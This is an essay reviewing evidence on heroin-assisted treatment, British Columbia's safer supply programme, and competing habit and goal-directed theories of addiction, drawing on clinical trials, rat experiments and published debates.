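Drug Policy Facts' *Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Crime Reduction* quotes the conclusion of Denis Ribeaud's 2004 analysis of crime among the Swiss patients. Ribeaud found reductions in theft and other property crime, drug dealing, and even the use and possession of drugs other than heroin. He attributed these to less pressure to raise money, but also to the routine of attending two or three times a day, the counselling and social support, and the distance from open drug scenes. The drop in other drug offences supports his view that these other factors mattered, because free heroin does not pay for cocaine or make it less attractive.

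A World Health Organization panel had raised the same difficulty in 1999. According to *NAOMI*, an article on setting up the Canadian trial, the panel accepted that the Swiss patients had improved but could not tell how much was due to heroin and how much to the accompanying services. In the German trial, both groups received special psychosocial support, so support alone can't explain why the heroin group did better. However, heroin patients normally have to come to the clinic more often, and a trial of this kind cannot separate the drug's effects from those of the daily routine it imposes.

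### Does the dose keep rising?

In *Striatal resting-state connectivity after long-term diacetylmorphine treatment in opioid-dependent patients*, Schaub, Vogel and colleagues (2022) followed 22 patients of a heroin clinic in Basel for about nine years. The average daily dose hardly changed, although tolerance might lead one to expect it to rise every year. It was 346 mg at the start and 352 mg at the end, counting each milligram taken by mouth as half a milligram injected. Some patients had switched to oral heroin, so the average injected dose fell to 235 mg. Two patients no longer took prescribed heroin at all.

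These patients had been in heroin treatment for more than seven years on average when the study began, and they could join only if their dose had not changed for three months. The study is therefore good evidence that doses do not gradually rise among settled patients, but it doesn't show how these patients reached 346 mg.

Schaub and colleagues had found earlier that a heroin injection still gave long-term patients a rush. The patients also still craved heroin. Their scores on a craving questionnaire, which they filled in shortly after a dose, did not change significantly over the nine years. It seems that people can keep wanting the drug without wanting ever more of it.

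In the Canadian trial, the average dose was only about 390 mg a day, although the limit was 1,000 mg. If most patients had wanted as much as they could get, the average should have been much nearer the limit. This is evidence against the idea that the dose stayed level because doctors refused to raise it, which is a reasonable worry because a patient who asks for more has to persuade somebody.

Evidence from people with no limit on their supply is less reassuring. In Tajikistan, people injected much more often when heroin was plentiful. De Quincey, who could buy as much laudanum as he liked, reached 8,000 drops a day, though he writes that he once cut this to 1,000 with little effort. Clinic patients probably keep to a steady dose partly because of the clinic's rules and partly because they know they can get another dose tomorrow. No trial has given dependent people an unlimited supply to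 take home, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### What fills the time?

Some patients find work. In the main Swiss study, the proportion with a permanent job rose from 14 to 32 percent. In the German trial, employment rose from 4.4 to 10.6 percent. *Reduction in Cerebral Perfusion after Heroin Administration*, a brain-imaging study, reports that seven of 15 patients had jobs after about seven years of heroin treatment.

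"Before, I spent my time stealing," Klaus told Minutella. He said he was always either thinking about drugs and money or in withdrawal. Now he spends no time on that and has advanced at work. But the German figures suggest that Klaus is unusual, and a reporter who visits a clinic at noon to find out whether the treatment works is likely to write about a patient with a job.

Employment more than doubled in the German trial, but almost nine in ten patients still had no job. That unemployment is the best evidence that addicts with a guaranteed supply do little besides take the drug, but it isn't strong evidence. The patients had typically been dependent for many years, and people with a criminal record, poor health and no recent employer might struggle to find work even if they gave up heroin. O'Donnell's men in Kentucky, who mostly had occupations to go back to, did far better on a legal supply.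 Patients without a job may also be looking after a child or a sick parent, which employment figures don't include.

In Norway, a University of Oslo evaluation found similarly modest improvements in most heroin patients' health and quality of life, and these came gradually. Close follow-up by staff was at least as important as the heroin, according to Forskning.no's *De får heroin som medisin* (2026), an article the university produced and paid for. If that is right, a reliable supply mainly gives people time and some peace of mind, and many need help to make use of them.

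Some patients fill part of the time with other drugs. Nine of the 22 patients in Basel used cocaine at the start of the study, and ten did nine years later. The clinic didn't supply cocaine, so those who used it presumably still had to deal with sellers. Heroin treatment ends much of the hustle for people who mainly want heroin, but less of it for people who also want drugs the clinic doesn't provide.

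### Safer supply in British Columbia

Staff at heroin clinics watch patients take nearly every dose, but British Columbia let many patients take prescribed drugs home. In March 2020 the province issued emergency guidance so that people could isolate during the COVID-19 pandemic without going into withdrawal. In 2021 it widened the policy to steer people away from toxic street drugs. Doctors and nurse practitioners prescribed opioids, stimulants and tranquillisers, most commonly hydromorphone, a strong opioid sold as Dilaudid.

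This "safer supply" is a better test of what people do with drugs when nobody is watching, and some people sold theirs. *What Ending Safe Supply Would Change in B.C.* (2026), an article on a Vancouver community website, reports that a "significant proportion" of prescribed opioids was diverted, according to leaked slides from the province's health ministry. The operations manager of a support organisation in Victoria said that hydromorphone tablets sold for as little as a few dollars and that his outreach workers saw the tablets reach teenagers.

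Nobody seems to have measured the proportion well. The leaked documents also alleged that about 60 pharmacies were involved in diversion, according to Castanet's *B.C. requires witness for those using supply drugs to stop diversion* (2025), so patients may not have organised all of it. A patient who sells his tablets could be using the money to buy fentanyl, which is much stronger. In that case he is still seeking the drug he wants, because the province guaranteed him a different one. A patient could also sell his tablets to pay his rent, or share them with a friend in withdrawal.

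In February 2025 the province began requiring new patients to take each dose in front of a health professional, and on 30 December it extended the rule to nearly all patients. It made exceptions for stable patients in remote, rural or Indigenous communities where a pharmacy is hard to reach, for patients whose work or school hours rule out daily visits, and for some after-hours doses when people are starting treatment such as methadone. Enrolment had fallen from a peak of about 5,000 to about 3,000 by October 2025.

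Claire Rattée, then a Conservative opposition politician, argued that the drop after the announcement suggested that many people had been in the programme to sell the drugs. Jess Wilder, an addiction doctor in Nanaimo, described patients who were becoming unstable without their medication, and pharmacies that lacked the staff to supervise doses. Enrolment would fall under either explanation, so the drop doesn't show which is right. The number of hydromorphone patients had peaked at more than 4,500 in March 2023, almost two years before the announcement, and was about 2,200 by July 2025. Some of that decline may well have come before the new rule, which would weaken Rattée's argument.

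On 24 November 2026 the new Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, told three ministers, including Rattée, to end safer supply. He also told the health minister to move money to prevention and recovery, Gamage (2026) reports in *BC Shouldn’t Pit Harm Reduction Against Treatment, Doctor Says*. Harm-reduction advocates had already warned that overdose deaths might rise if he ended safer supply, according to *Doctors, advocates fear end of safer supply under new B.C. Conservative government* (Joveski, 2026). Recent figures don't clearly support either side. In May 2026 the province recorded 109 deaths from toxic drugs, the fewest in a month since February 2020, but also a record number of overdose calls. The street supply was changing at the same time as the prescribing rules.

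### When the supply is threatened

When the Dutch trial ended, patients had to stop the prescribed heroin and continue on methadone alone. Of the 115 people who had improved on heroin, 94 (82 percent) rapidly got worse, and many went back to illegal heroin. For most of them, improvement evidently still depended on receiving prescribed heroin, even after a year of stability.

The Swiss patients' improvements lasted even after they left treatment, which seems to contradict this. That is probably because people in Switzerland generally left when they were ready or moved to something else, whereas the Dutch trial stopped everyone's heroin on a schedule. Reuter's review reports that 60 percent of those who left one Swiss programme sought other addiction treatment.

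The Canadian trial, the North American Opiate Medication Initiative (NAOMI), also ended treatment on a schedule. Of 139 people who received injectable heroin or hydromorphone, 95 had to stop when their year was over. Another 16 had already chosen to move to oral treatment, and 28 had withdrawn or dropped out. So almost a third gave up or lost a free supply of injectable opioids before their year was over. The German retention figure is similar. Some of these people may have gone to jail or broken clinic rules, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people dependent on heroin will always do whatever it takes to protect a supply.

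Those who lost their supply had three months to move to methadone, detoxification or another conventional treatment, and the study offered them nothing after that. Former participants later organised and campaigned, but too late to save their own prescriptions. *Yet they failed to do so* presents their recommendations and a call for action.

Patients in the next Vancouver trial, SALOME, had more success. The trial compared injected heroin with injected hydromorphone in 202 people. As patients finished, their doctors asked the federal health department for permission to keep prescribing heroin, and in September 2013 it approved about 20 of the requests. The health minister, Rona Ambrose, objected, and within weeks the government changed the regulations to prohibit further approvals. In November, five patients and Providence Health Care, the organisation that ran the clinic, went to court,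 arguing that the new rules violated the patients' constitutional rights. In May 2014 the Supreme Court of British Columbia granted an injunction that let doctors apply again for patients from the trial, and some of them began receiving heroin later that year. A new federal government lifted the prohibition in 2016.

The five patients told a court and the newspapers that they used heroin instead of hiding it. They also pursued a goal that would take months or longer to reach. By the formula for delay discounting, a person with the average discount rate of the opioid group described earlier would value a reward six months away at about 6 percent of its full worth. Either these five were unusually patient, or people can plan much further ahead when they are not looking for the next dose. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since withdrawal appears to make people discount the future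 more steeply.

The case is limited evidence of resourcefulness. Only five of the 202 people in the trial were plaintiffs, and a hospital organisation and several lawyers did much of the work. Suing isn't specific to addiction either, because a kidney patient might also sue a government that tried to end his dialysis. The SALOME patients had good reason to expect to get worse without treatment, as most of the Dutch patients had, so their lawsuit is better described as defending a treatment that worked than as guarding a hoard. But the case counts against the claim that supplied addicts are inert, because the plaintiffs acted promptly and effectively when they had something to lose.

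Elsewhere, patients have had less say over whether programmes survive. A heroin programme in Middlesbrough, in north-east England, opened in 2019 and closed in 2022 after its funding ended, although *‘This is hardcore’*, a study of its patients' experiences, describes the international evidence for such treatment as consistently positive. Norway's two clinics, by contrast, opened in 2022 as a five-year trial, and both will offer the treatment permanently from 2027, according to Klokstad (2026), in *Får heroin av staten*.

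### Doctors and William Halsted

Clinics cap and supervise a patient's supply, and the patient can lose it by breaking the rules. People who control their own supply are a stricter test of what guaranteed access does. Some doctors, for example, handle opioids every day and know how to dose them.

Anaesthetists have especially easy access to drugs. *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009* (Warner et al., 2013) examined the records of 44,612 American trainees and found 384 with evidence of a substance use disorder during training. Injected opioids were the most common drugs. At least 28 of the 384 died during training, all from causes related to their drug use, despite their expert knowledge and nearby supply.

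The trainees' supply was not really guaranteed, though, because they generally had to take drugs meant for patients and falsify records to hide what was missing. The study also includes only people whose problem was noticed, so a doctor who took a steady dose for thirty years and did his job well would probably never appear in such figures.

The American surgeon William Halsted was that kind of doctor. In 1884 he began experimenting on himself with cocaine as a local anaesthetic and became dependent on it. After treatment in hospital he was dependent on morphine instead. He later became the first chief of surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital, where he introduced rubber gloves into the operating room, developed a radical operation for breast cancer that surgeons used for decades, and created a training system that many American hospitals copied.

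Halsted's colleague William Osler knew that Halsted was still taking morphine when most people believed he had recovered, and wrote about it in a private history of the hospital that remained sealed until 1969. According to Osler, Halsted could not at first get below three grains a day, roughly 200 mg, but could work comfortably on that amount. He later got down to half as much and may eventually have stopped, although nobody was capping his dose.

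Halsted's case shows that a dependent person with a secure supply need not go idle, but it shows little more than that. He had extraordinary ability, money, and at least one powerful friend, the pathologist William Welch, who brought him to Baltimore. He was also sociable and energetic when young, but later became aloof, often stayed away from the hospital and left many operations to his assistants, though he remained extremely productive. Morphine may have caused this change, but so could cocaine, shame or the strain of keeping a secret.

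Halsted also had to protect his supply, even though he could easily afford morphine and knew how to get it. Discovery could have ended his career, so he spent some thirty years hiding his history of morphine use from nearly everyone he worked with, and largely succeeded.

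## Drug-seeking as habit

Halsted's long concealment must have taken a good deal of planning. Yet one of the leading theories of addiction holds that drug-seeking often becomes a habit, triggered by familiar cues and carried out without considering whether the result is still worth having. Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, neuroscientists at the University of Cambridge, published the best-known version of this theory in 2005. If they are right, someone could search hard for a drug and still be passive in one sense, because cues in their surroundings would be triggering the search.

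### From choice to habit to compulsion

People usually first take a drug because they expect to like its effects. At this stage their drug-seeking is goal-directed, so they would stop if they no longer wanted the drug. But according to Everitt, each rewarding use also strengthens a link between the surroundings and whatever the person did there to get the drug. Eventually the surroundings can trigger the behaviour on their own, so a daily walk to the same corner could become a habit.

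In some people, the prefrontal cortex then loses its ability to restrain the habit. They keep seeking the drug even when it leads to punishment or other harm, and Everitt and Robbins call this compulsion.

Everitt and Robbins link these changes to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. They propose that control passes from its lower (ventral) part, which responds strongly to reward, to its upper (dorsal) part. Within the dorsal striatum, the inner region supports goal-directed action, and the outer region, the dorsolateral striatum, supports habits.

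Everitt describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for cocaine that came only after a long delay. In the meantime, their pressing switched on a light they had learned to associate with the drug. Early in training, blocking dopamine in the inner region reduced the rats' seeking, but blocking it in the outer region did not. After weeks of training, the pattern reversed. This is good evidence that control of seeking had moved to a different region, but weaker evidence that the rats no longer cared what they were working for, because the researchers had not changed how much the rats valued the cocaine.

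### Devaluing the reward

Outcome devaluation is the standard way to find out whether an animal cares. With food, it works like this:

1. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it sick after eating.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

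A rat that presses because it expects the food should now press less than a rat that still wants the food. If it presses just as much, researchers call the pressing a habit. The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, because otherwise the rat could taste the food, find it disgusting, and learn during the test to stop pressing.

Injected cocaine is harder to devalue. Everitt explains that a rat full of cocaine is so stimulated that its lever pressing is hard to interpret, and that making a rat sick does little to put it off a drug it has not swallowed. One solution is to use the separate seeking and taking levers described earlier and make the taking lever worthless.

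A formula from computer science shows why an agent might keep pressing the seeking lever anyway. The agent stores a value, Q, for each action in each situation and updates it after performing the action:

Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q′ is the highest stored value among the actions available next. The learning rate, α, determines how far each experience moves the stored value, and γ determines how heavily future rewards count.

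Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and a press on the taking lever brings cocaine worth 10 and ends the trial. Seeking and taking both start with a value of 0. After the first trial, taking has a value of 5 and seeking is still at 0. On the second trial, seeking brings no reward but leads to the taking lever, so its value becomes 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

| After trial | Value of seeking | Value of taking |
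|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

The experimenter now gives the agent only the taking lever, which no longer delivers cocaine. After ten presses, the value of taking has fallen from 10 to about 0.01. The value of seeking is still 9, because the agent has had no chance to press the seeking lever during this time. When that lever returns, the agent will therefore start pressing it as readily as before, even though it has learned that the taking lever is useless. A goal-directed agent would infer that seeking is now useless too and would not press the seeking lever.

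The agent's first wasted press would lower the value of seeking from 9 to 4.5. Habits can therefore change, but only through new experience. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, a review critical of the theory, describes compulsion as a habit that even direct experience no longer changes. That would be like setting α to zero in the formula.

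### The two-stage task

Researchers also use stored values to study people's choices. In the two-stage task, a participant first chooses between two pictures, A and B. A leads to a green pair of pictures on 70 percent of trials and a blue pair on the other 30 percent, while B does the reverse. The participant then picks one picture from that pair and may win money. The payoffs change slowly, so participants benefit from keeping track of them.

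Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly gets the blue pair, and wins. If she relies on stored values, she will tend to choose A again, because A was followed by money. If she uses her knowledge of how the task works, she will switch to B, which is more likely to take her back to the blue pair. Researchers call the first choice model-free and the second model-based, and often treat them as habitual and goal-directed, respectively.

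Treating measures of model-free learning as measures of habit may be a mistake. Ersche (2024), who defends habit theory, writes in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that they have poor validity for this purpose. A participant who repeats a choice because it was just rewarded is reacting to one recent outcome, whereas habits are supposed to need a lot of practice.

### Habits in rats

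Hogarth reviews four studies that provide the most direct support for the theory. In these studies, rats learned to work for both a drug and food. Devaluing the food reduced their food-seeking, but devaluing the drug did not reduce their drug-seeking. In eight of 11 other studies, rats exposed to drugs also came to work for food out of habit. Hogarth objects that it is unclear how a habit of seeking food would make anyone dependent on a drug.

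Rats given the same training do not all form habits. Veros, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, trained 32 male rats to use a seeking lever and a taking lever for cocaine. They then let the rats press the taking lever for 13 days without cocaine, and tested them for five minutes with only the seeking lever. Later they restored the cocaine and repeated the test. They classed a rat as goal-directed if it pressed at most 70 percent as often in the first test as in the second, and as habitual if it pressed at least 80 percent as often. Seventeen rats were goal-directed, 12 were habitual and three were in between.

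Ten of these rats had received six extra days of training to encourage habits, and six of the ten became habitual. Of the 22 with standard training, 15 were goal-directed, six were habitual and one was in between. So most rats on the standard schedule were still goal-directed after at least two weeks of cocaine, though more training may well have changed that.

Even some of the "habitual" rats may have been pursuing a goal. On the last day of devaluation they pressed the taking lever about 50 times on average, compared with 13 times for the goal-directed rats. The numbers varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant, but some rats may not have learned that the lever was worthless. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that inadequate devaluation can lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

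Veros and colleagues also examined the dorsolateral striatum, where earlier research on food had linked habits to stronger connections between nerve cells. They found no such strengthening in the habitual rats. They did find preliminary signs that the incoming nerve fibres released their chemical messenger differently, so the region may still be involved in some other way.

Habits can also keep an animal away from a drug. In *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative* (2019), Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed let 25 thirsty rats choose between cocaine and water, and 24 preferred water. They then let the rats drink as much water as they liked before and during the sessions. The rats kept choosing water, although they left it undrunk about half the time in the first six of these sessions, and they did not clearly prefer cocaine until the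 seventh. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* reports a similar result with saccharin, a sweetener.

Hogarth gives two reasons to doubt that laboratory habits explain much human drug use. First, rats seldom show these habits when they have two levers for two different rewards, and people usually have many options. This fits *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, in which cocaine-treated rats that had learned two actions for two rewards responded normally to devaluation. Second, habits tend to disappear once the lever delivers the devalued reward again, and people who seek drugs usually get them at least some of the time. The rats that kept choosing water are an exception to both patterns, since they had a choice and received the water. But their habit was for water, so it does not show that a drug habit would be equally persistent.

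### Seeking under punishment

Researchers usually test for compulsion by giving rats mild foot shocks while they seek a drug. Lipton, Gonzales and Citri (2019) report in *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* that rats with a long history of taking cocaine may keep seeking it despite punishment, and that inactivating the dorsolateral striatum prevents this.

In *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023) tested for habits before and after punishment. For four days they shocked 54 rats on a random third of trials, after the rats had finished seeking and before the taking lever appeared. They classed a rat as resistant if it still completed at least 65 percent of its usual number of trials on the fourth day.

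Rats' habits before the punishment did not predict which of them would resist it. Afterwards, the more resistant rats tended to be more habitual, while many of the males that had cut back had become more goal-directed. Jones and colleagues conclude that the problem is failing to give up a habit when circumstances change, rather than having one.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The correlation between resistance and later habit was 0.43 in females and 0.35 in males, and the result for males was not statistically significant. Some resistant rats were goal-directed. The researchers devalued cocaine by giving the rats a dose just before the test, the method Everitt finds hard to interpret. Their earlier work gives the test some support, because damage to the dorsolateral striatum made rats goal-directed on it, as habit theory predicts. They also found a similar pattern in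 rats working for food, so inflexible habits may not be specific to drugs.

A rat may also accept shocks simply because it wants the drug very much. Hogarth found 15 studies that measured both resistance to shock and how much the animals valued the drug, for example by how hard they would work for it. In 11 of them, the more resistant animals also valued the drug more. Jones and colleagues mention a third possibility, that some animals never learn that their pressing causes the shocks.

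Fouyssac, Hynes and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation*, give another reason not to treat compulsion as just a stronger habit. They compared rats that persisted under punishment with rats that gave up. In the persistent rats, a gene involved in clearing dopamine was less active in one part of the ventral striatum, but not in the dorsolateral striatum, which supports habits. This is only one gene, and the dorsolateral striatum could still differ in other ways.

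### Tests in people

Hogarth reviews 11 outcome-devaluation tests in people who used drugs. In each test, participants chose between two responses that led to different outcomes, and the researchers then made one outcome less valuable. Three tests found signs of habit:

| Participants | How researchers devalued the outcome | Signs of habit? | Knowledge of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adult smokers (4 tests) | Satiety, health warnings or nicotine replacement | No | Accurate |
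| People seeking drug treatment (2 tests) | Satiety | No | Accurate |
| People dependent on cocaine, and heavy smokers (1 test each) | Disconnecting the source of a shock or unpleasant noise | No | Accurate |
| People dependent on alcohol (1 test) | Telling them it no longer earned points | Yes | Impaired |
| People dependent on cocaine (1 test) | Telling them it no longer earned points | Yes | Impaired |
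| Heavy smokers (1 test) | Telling them it no longer earned points | In more dependent smokers | Impaired in more dependent smokers |

*Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes a task of the kind used in the last three rows. Participants learn whether to press a left or right button for each of several pictures, and a correct press earns a particular outcome. The experimenter then tells them which outcomes are now worthless. When the pictures appear again, participants should press only for those that still lead to a valuable outcome. Researchers count any other press as a "slip of action" and a sign of habit.

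Hogarth argues that people who lose interest in the task can produce the same result. A bored or tired participant may never learn which picture leads to which outcome, so he cannot tell which presses to withhold and looks habitual. In all three positive tests, the participants who seemed habitual also knew less about how the task worked. Some were also worse at remembering which button went with which picture, which someone with a strong habit should have learned.

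This is a serious objection to the three positive tests. The cocaine-dependent participants in the table came from a 2016 study led by Karen Ersche, and they showed no sign of habit on the shock task in the same study. People may pay more attention when they could get a shock, or their habits may form mainly around rewards. The results do not show which explanation is right.

The null results are also limited because a few minutes of pressing buttons for chocolate or tobacco points cannot recreate twenty years of smoking after breakfast. A person could have a strong habit around one drug without being unusually prone to form new habits in a laboratory.

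The two-stage task has produced similarly mixed results. Of the nine tests Hogarth lists, four claimed support for habit theory, and one of those four results was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for participants' processing speed. None of the nine included a check that participants understood the task. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* reports reduced goal-directed control in alcohol use disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, binge eating and gambling disorder, often in proportion to severity. These conditions could share a mechanism, or being unwell could make people worse at laboratory tasks.

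Ersche's later work uses contingency degradation, in which the experimenter breaks the link between an action and its reward. A goal-directed person should then act less. *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits* (Ersche, Lim and colleagues, 2021) used this method and a questionnaire about everyday routines with 48 people with cocaine use disorder and 42 controls. It linked automatic habits to lower glutamate turnover in the putamen, part of the dorsal striatum. The brain measurements covered 21 patients and 22 controls at one point in time, so they cannot show whether cocaine caused the difference.

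### Is addiction compulsive?

A group led by the psychiatrist Andreas Heinz challenged the theory's account of compulsion in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski et al., April 2024). They accepted that habits contribute to addiction but denied that habits generally turn into compulsions. They described a patient with OCD, alcohol dependence and a gambling problem, who found these experiences quite different. He performed his rituals to cope with distressing thoughts and could hardly bear to postpone them, whereas his craving for alcohol came on unexpectedly when something reminded him of drinking.

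The best argument Heinz and colleagues make is that a rat gets its shock within moments, whereas a drinker may not develop liver disease for years. A person who keeps drinking has therefore not shown that he would continue if each drink hurt him immediately. They also pointed out that 10 to 20 percent of alcohol-dependent patients stop or greatly reduce their drinking without professional help.

In her reply that August, Ersche argued that Heinz and colleagues had confused the symptoms of OCD with compulsivity in the psychological sense, which means continuing an action after it has become inappropriate. Habit theory does not imply that every habit becomes a compulsion, and most people can break their habits. She also wrote that the harm does not have to be immediate, because many patients already know about it and are undeterred. She conceded that habits may not be the only route to compulsion,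 since poor inhibitory control can also affect goal-directed actions.

In the same exchange, Hogarth compared theories that attribute poor test performance to drug use, while ignoring social disadvantage, with racist theories of intelligence. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, rejected this comparison and said they did not regard habits as an intellectual impairment. They noted that without habits, nobody could drive while having a complex discussion. They also said Ersche's definition of compulsion was broad enough to cover behaviour in bipolar and psychotic disorders. In their view, habitual and goal-directed control differ in degree, and drug use can become habitual without any general loss of goal-directed control.

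Ersche criticised Heinz and colleagues for relying on Hogarth's qualitative comparison of studies and ignoring quantitative meta-analyses. Heinz and colleagues replied that they had not cited Hogarth's review, although their 2024 paper lists it as a reference. More usefully, they cited a 2024 meta-analysis of animal research on alcohol, which found a gradual transition between goal-directed and habitual behaviour and distinguished habits from compulsion.

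The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since neither thinks addicted people are automatons. Heinz and colleagues seem right about timing. A person who knows about a distant harm may give it little weight, as research on delay discounting would predict. He would then be making a choice he might later regret, and his persistence would not show that a habit had taken over.

### Can a habit find a new dealer?

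The main objection to habit theory is that a habit is a practised response to a familiar situation, so it cannot solve a new problem. People who buy illegal drugs often face new problems, such as when a dealer is arrested, a pharmacist gets a new database, or a relative changes the locks. An agent that relied only on stored values would have no value for a plan it had never tried, and could find a solution only by trial and error. The new heroin users in Boston who got experienced users to buy for them had evidently worked out a plan instead. Rats that solve puzzles for cocaine present the same difficulty for the theory.

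The objection depends on how often the problems are new. A man who calls his second dealer whenever the first does not answer may have done it a hundred times. Steering buyers to the same apartment every day could also become routine. Habit may therefore explain more of the daily search for heroin than its variety suggests, but it explains much less convincingly how someone invents a story for a suspicious doctor.

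A defender could reply that drug-taking becomes habitual while drug-seeking remains goal-directed. Preparing an injection involves much the same movements every time, and many smokers light a cigarette without thinking about it. But this reply gives up much of the theory, since Everitt and Robbins are mainly trying to explain seeking. It also conflicts with evidence from rats. According to Fouyssac and colleagues, rats that get cocaine for every lever press remain goal-directed, while those that seek it over long delays develop habits. The delay probably weakens the connection between the rat's actions and the drug.

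Another possible reply is that a cue triggers a habit of seeking, which then leads to planning. Someone might get off the train at his old dealer's station without deciding to, and only then start working out how to pay. Fouyssac and colleagues argue that cue-driven habits sustain long searches for drugs. But their rats spent each 15-minute search pressing the same lever, so the experiments are better evidence of persistence than of ingenuity.

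A simpler explanation of what happens at the station is that cues make people expect the drug, and they then seek it as a goal. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* describes this view as a rival to the habit account. One way to decide between them would be to devalue the drug after the search had begun. Suppose the man remembered that he had recently had an injection of naltrexone, which would block the heroin's effects. If he then went home, his planning had depended on what he expected from the drug. If he kept devising ways to buy heroin that he knew would do nothing for him, the habit account would look much stronger.

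Ersche answers that drug use may become habitual in a stable environment and remain goal-directed when opportunities are unpredictable. This seems the most plausible version of the theory, but oddly, it implies that habit would best describe someone with a fixed routine, such as Klaus at his heroin clinic, and would be least useful for explaining how a person with no reliable supply finds one.

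## Drug-seeking as goal-directed choice

If habit theory is least useful for explaining how a person finds a new supply, a theory of choice should be most useful there. Hogarth, whose review criticised habit theory, proposes such a theory, in which people seek a drug because they expect it to be worth having and know how to get it. Some expect more from it than others. In this theory, withdrawal, pain, anxiety and low mood raise the drug's expected value further, at least for people whom it relieves. That value can then temporarily outweigh a job, a family or a sincere wish to stop.

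On this theory, a dependent person is still pursuing goals, but one of them has become far too valuable.

### Measuring what a drug is worth

One way to measure a drug's value is to ask people how much of it they would use at a series of prices. Intensity of demand is the amount they would use if the drug were free or nearly free, and the breakpoint is the price at which they would buy none. A smoker who would smoke 30 cigarettes a day if they were free but buy none at $2 each has a higher intensity and a lower breakpoint than one who would smoke ten if they were free and still buy some at $3.

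Hogarth reports that more severe dependence, withdrawal, stress, depression and anxiety are all linked to higher demand. Reviews of this research find that dependence is tied more closely to intensity than to breakpoint, which suggests that dependent people differ more in how much they want the drug than in how little they mind paying for it. The purchases in these studies are usually imaginary, though, and people may not know what they would pay when ill.

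In choice experiments, people choose repeatedly between a drug and something else, such as food. In studies of heroin, cocaine, alcohol and tobacco, more dependent people choose the drug more often. They choose it less when the alternative is larger or the drug takes more effort. In one study, 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often, but a larger food reward or a delay to the alcohol reduced their alcohol choices as much as it did for students with fewer symptoms.

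The theory is circular if "high value" only means that a person often chooses the drug, because then the value can't explain the choice. It avoids this problem to the extent that researchers can change the drug's value separately and predict what the person will do. Researchers did this in the devaluation tests described earlier, in which smokers chose less tobacco after smoking their fill or seeing health warnings.

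A worsening mood can increase drug choice even in people who have just had the drug. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and food and then smoked until they had had enough. The researchers put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one, then offered the choice again. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, as one would expect after smoking, but those in a bad mood chose it more. In a second experiment, drinkers read a positive or negative statement before each choice. The negative statements increased the choice of alcohol among people who said they drank to cope with bad feelings.

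These experiments support the theory well for smokers and drinkers, but reading a gloomy sentence on a screen is very different from heroin withdrawal. The closest evidence comes from rats, which immediately sought more heroin when in withdrawal, even though none was being delivered. Hogarth also lists 30 studies in which using a drug to cope helped explain why psychological distress, abuse or other adversity was linked to heavier or more harmful use. All but four concerned drinking, and most measured everything at one time, so heavy use could have caused some of the distress.

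The theory's claim about mood is also less secure than its claim about value. Hogarth cites four studies in which bad moods or stress increased the desire for alcohol more in people who were more dependent, and nine that found no such relationship. He concludes that sensitivity to mood occurs mainly in people who have psychiatric symptoms or use drugs to cope. If he is right, it explains only some cases of dependence.

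### Rats that solve puzzles for cocaine

In most laboratory studies, rats get drugs by repeating one response, which encourages habits. In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (2017), Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues tried to prevent habits from forming. They quote the psychologist Stephen Tiffany, who argued in 1990 that a street addict could never fully automate getting heroin if he had to find a new way to do it every day.

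The researchers gave 34 male rats a new puzzle on each of 20 days. The rats had a wheel to turn, a lever to press and a hole to poke their noses into. In the fifteenth puzzle, a rat had to press the lever exactly four times and then turn the wheel twice. A tone sounded after each correct step, and a mistake, such as a fifth press, sent the rat back to the beginning. Solving the puzzle gave the rat five minutes with a separate lever that delivered cocaine with every press. After a 25-minute break, the rat could try again, up to ten times a day. A rat that was still stuck after 10 or 15 minutes got the cocaine lever at its next response, so that all the rats had similar access to the drug.

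The rats improved during each day, but even in the last few trials only about 45 percent of their attempts were correct. They started each day no better than they had started the day before. Yet over four weeks they worked faster, even though the puzzles got harder, and they took more cocaine.

Singer and colleagues then ranked 15 of the rats by how hard they would work for cocaine, how much shock they would accept to get it, and how long they kept pressing when it stopped coming. Five rats were in the top third on at least two of these measures. Before the puzzles, these five worked about as hard as the other ten and accepted about as much shock. Afterwards they worked much harder than the others and accepted stronger shocks. In a common laboratory model of relapse, they also pressed more for a light that had accompanied the cocaine. A ranking always puts some rats at the top, so it can't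 show what proportion became "addicted", and how much the five changed is better evidence.

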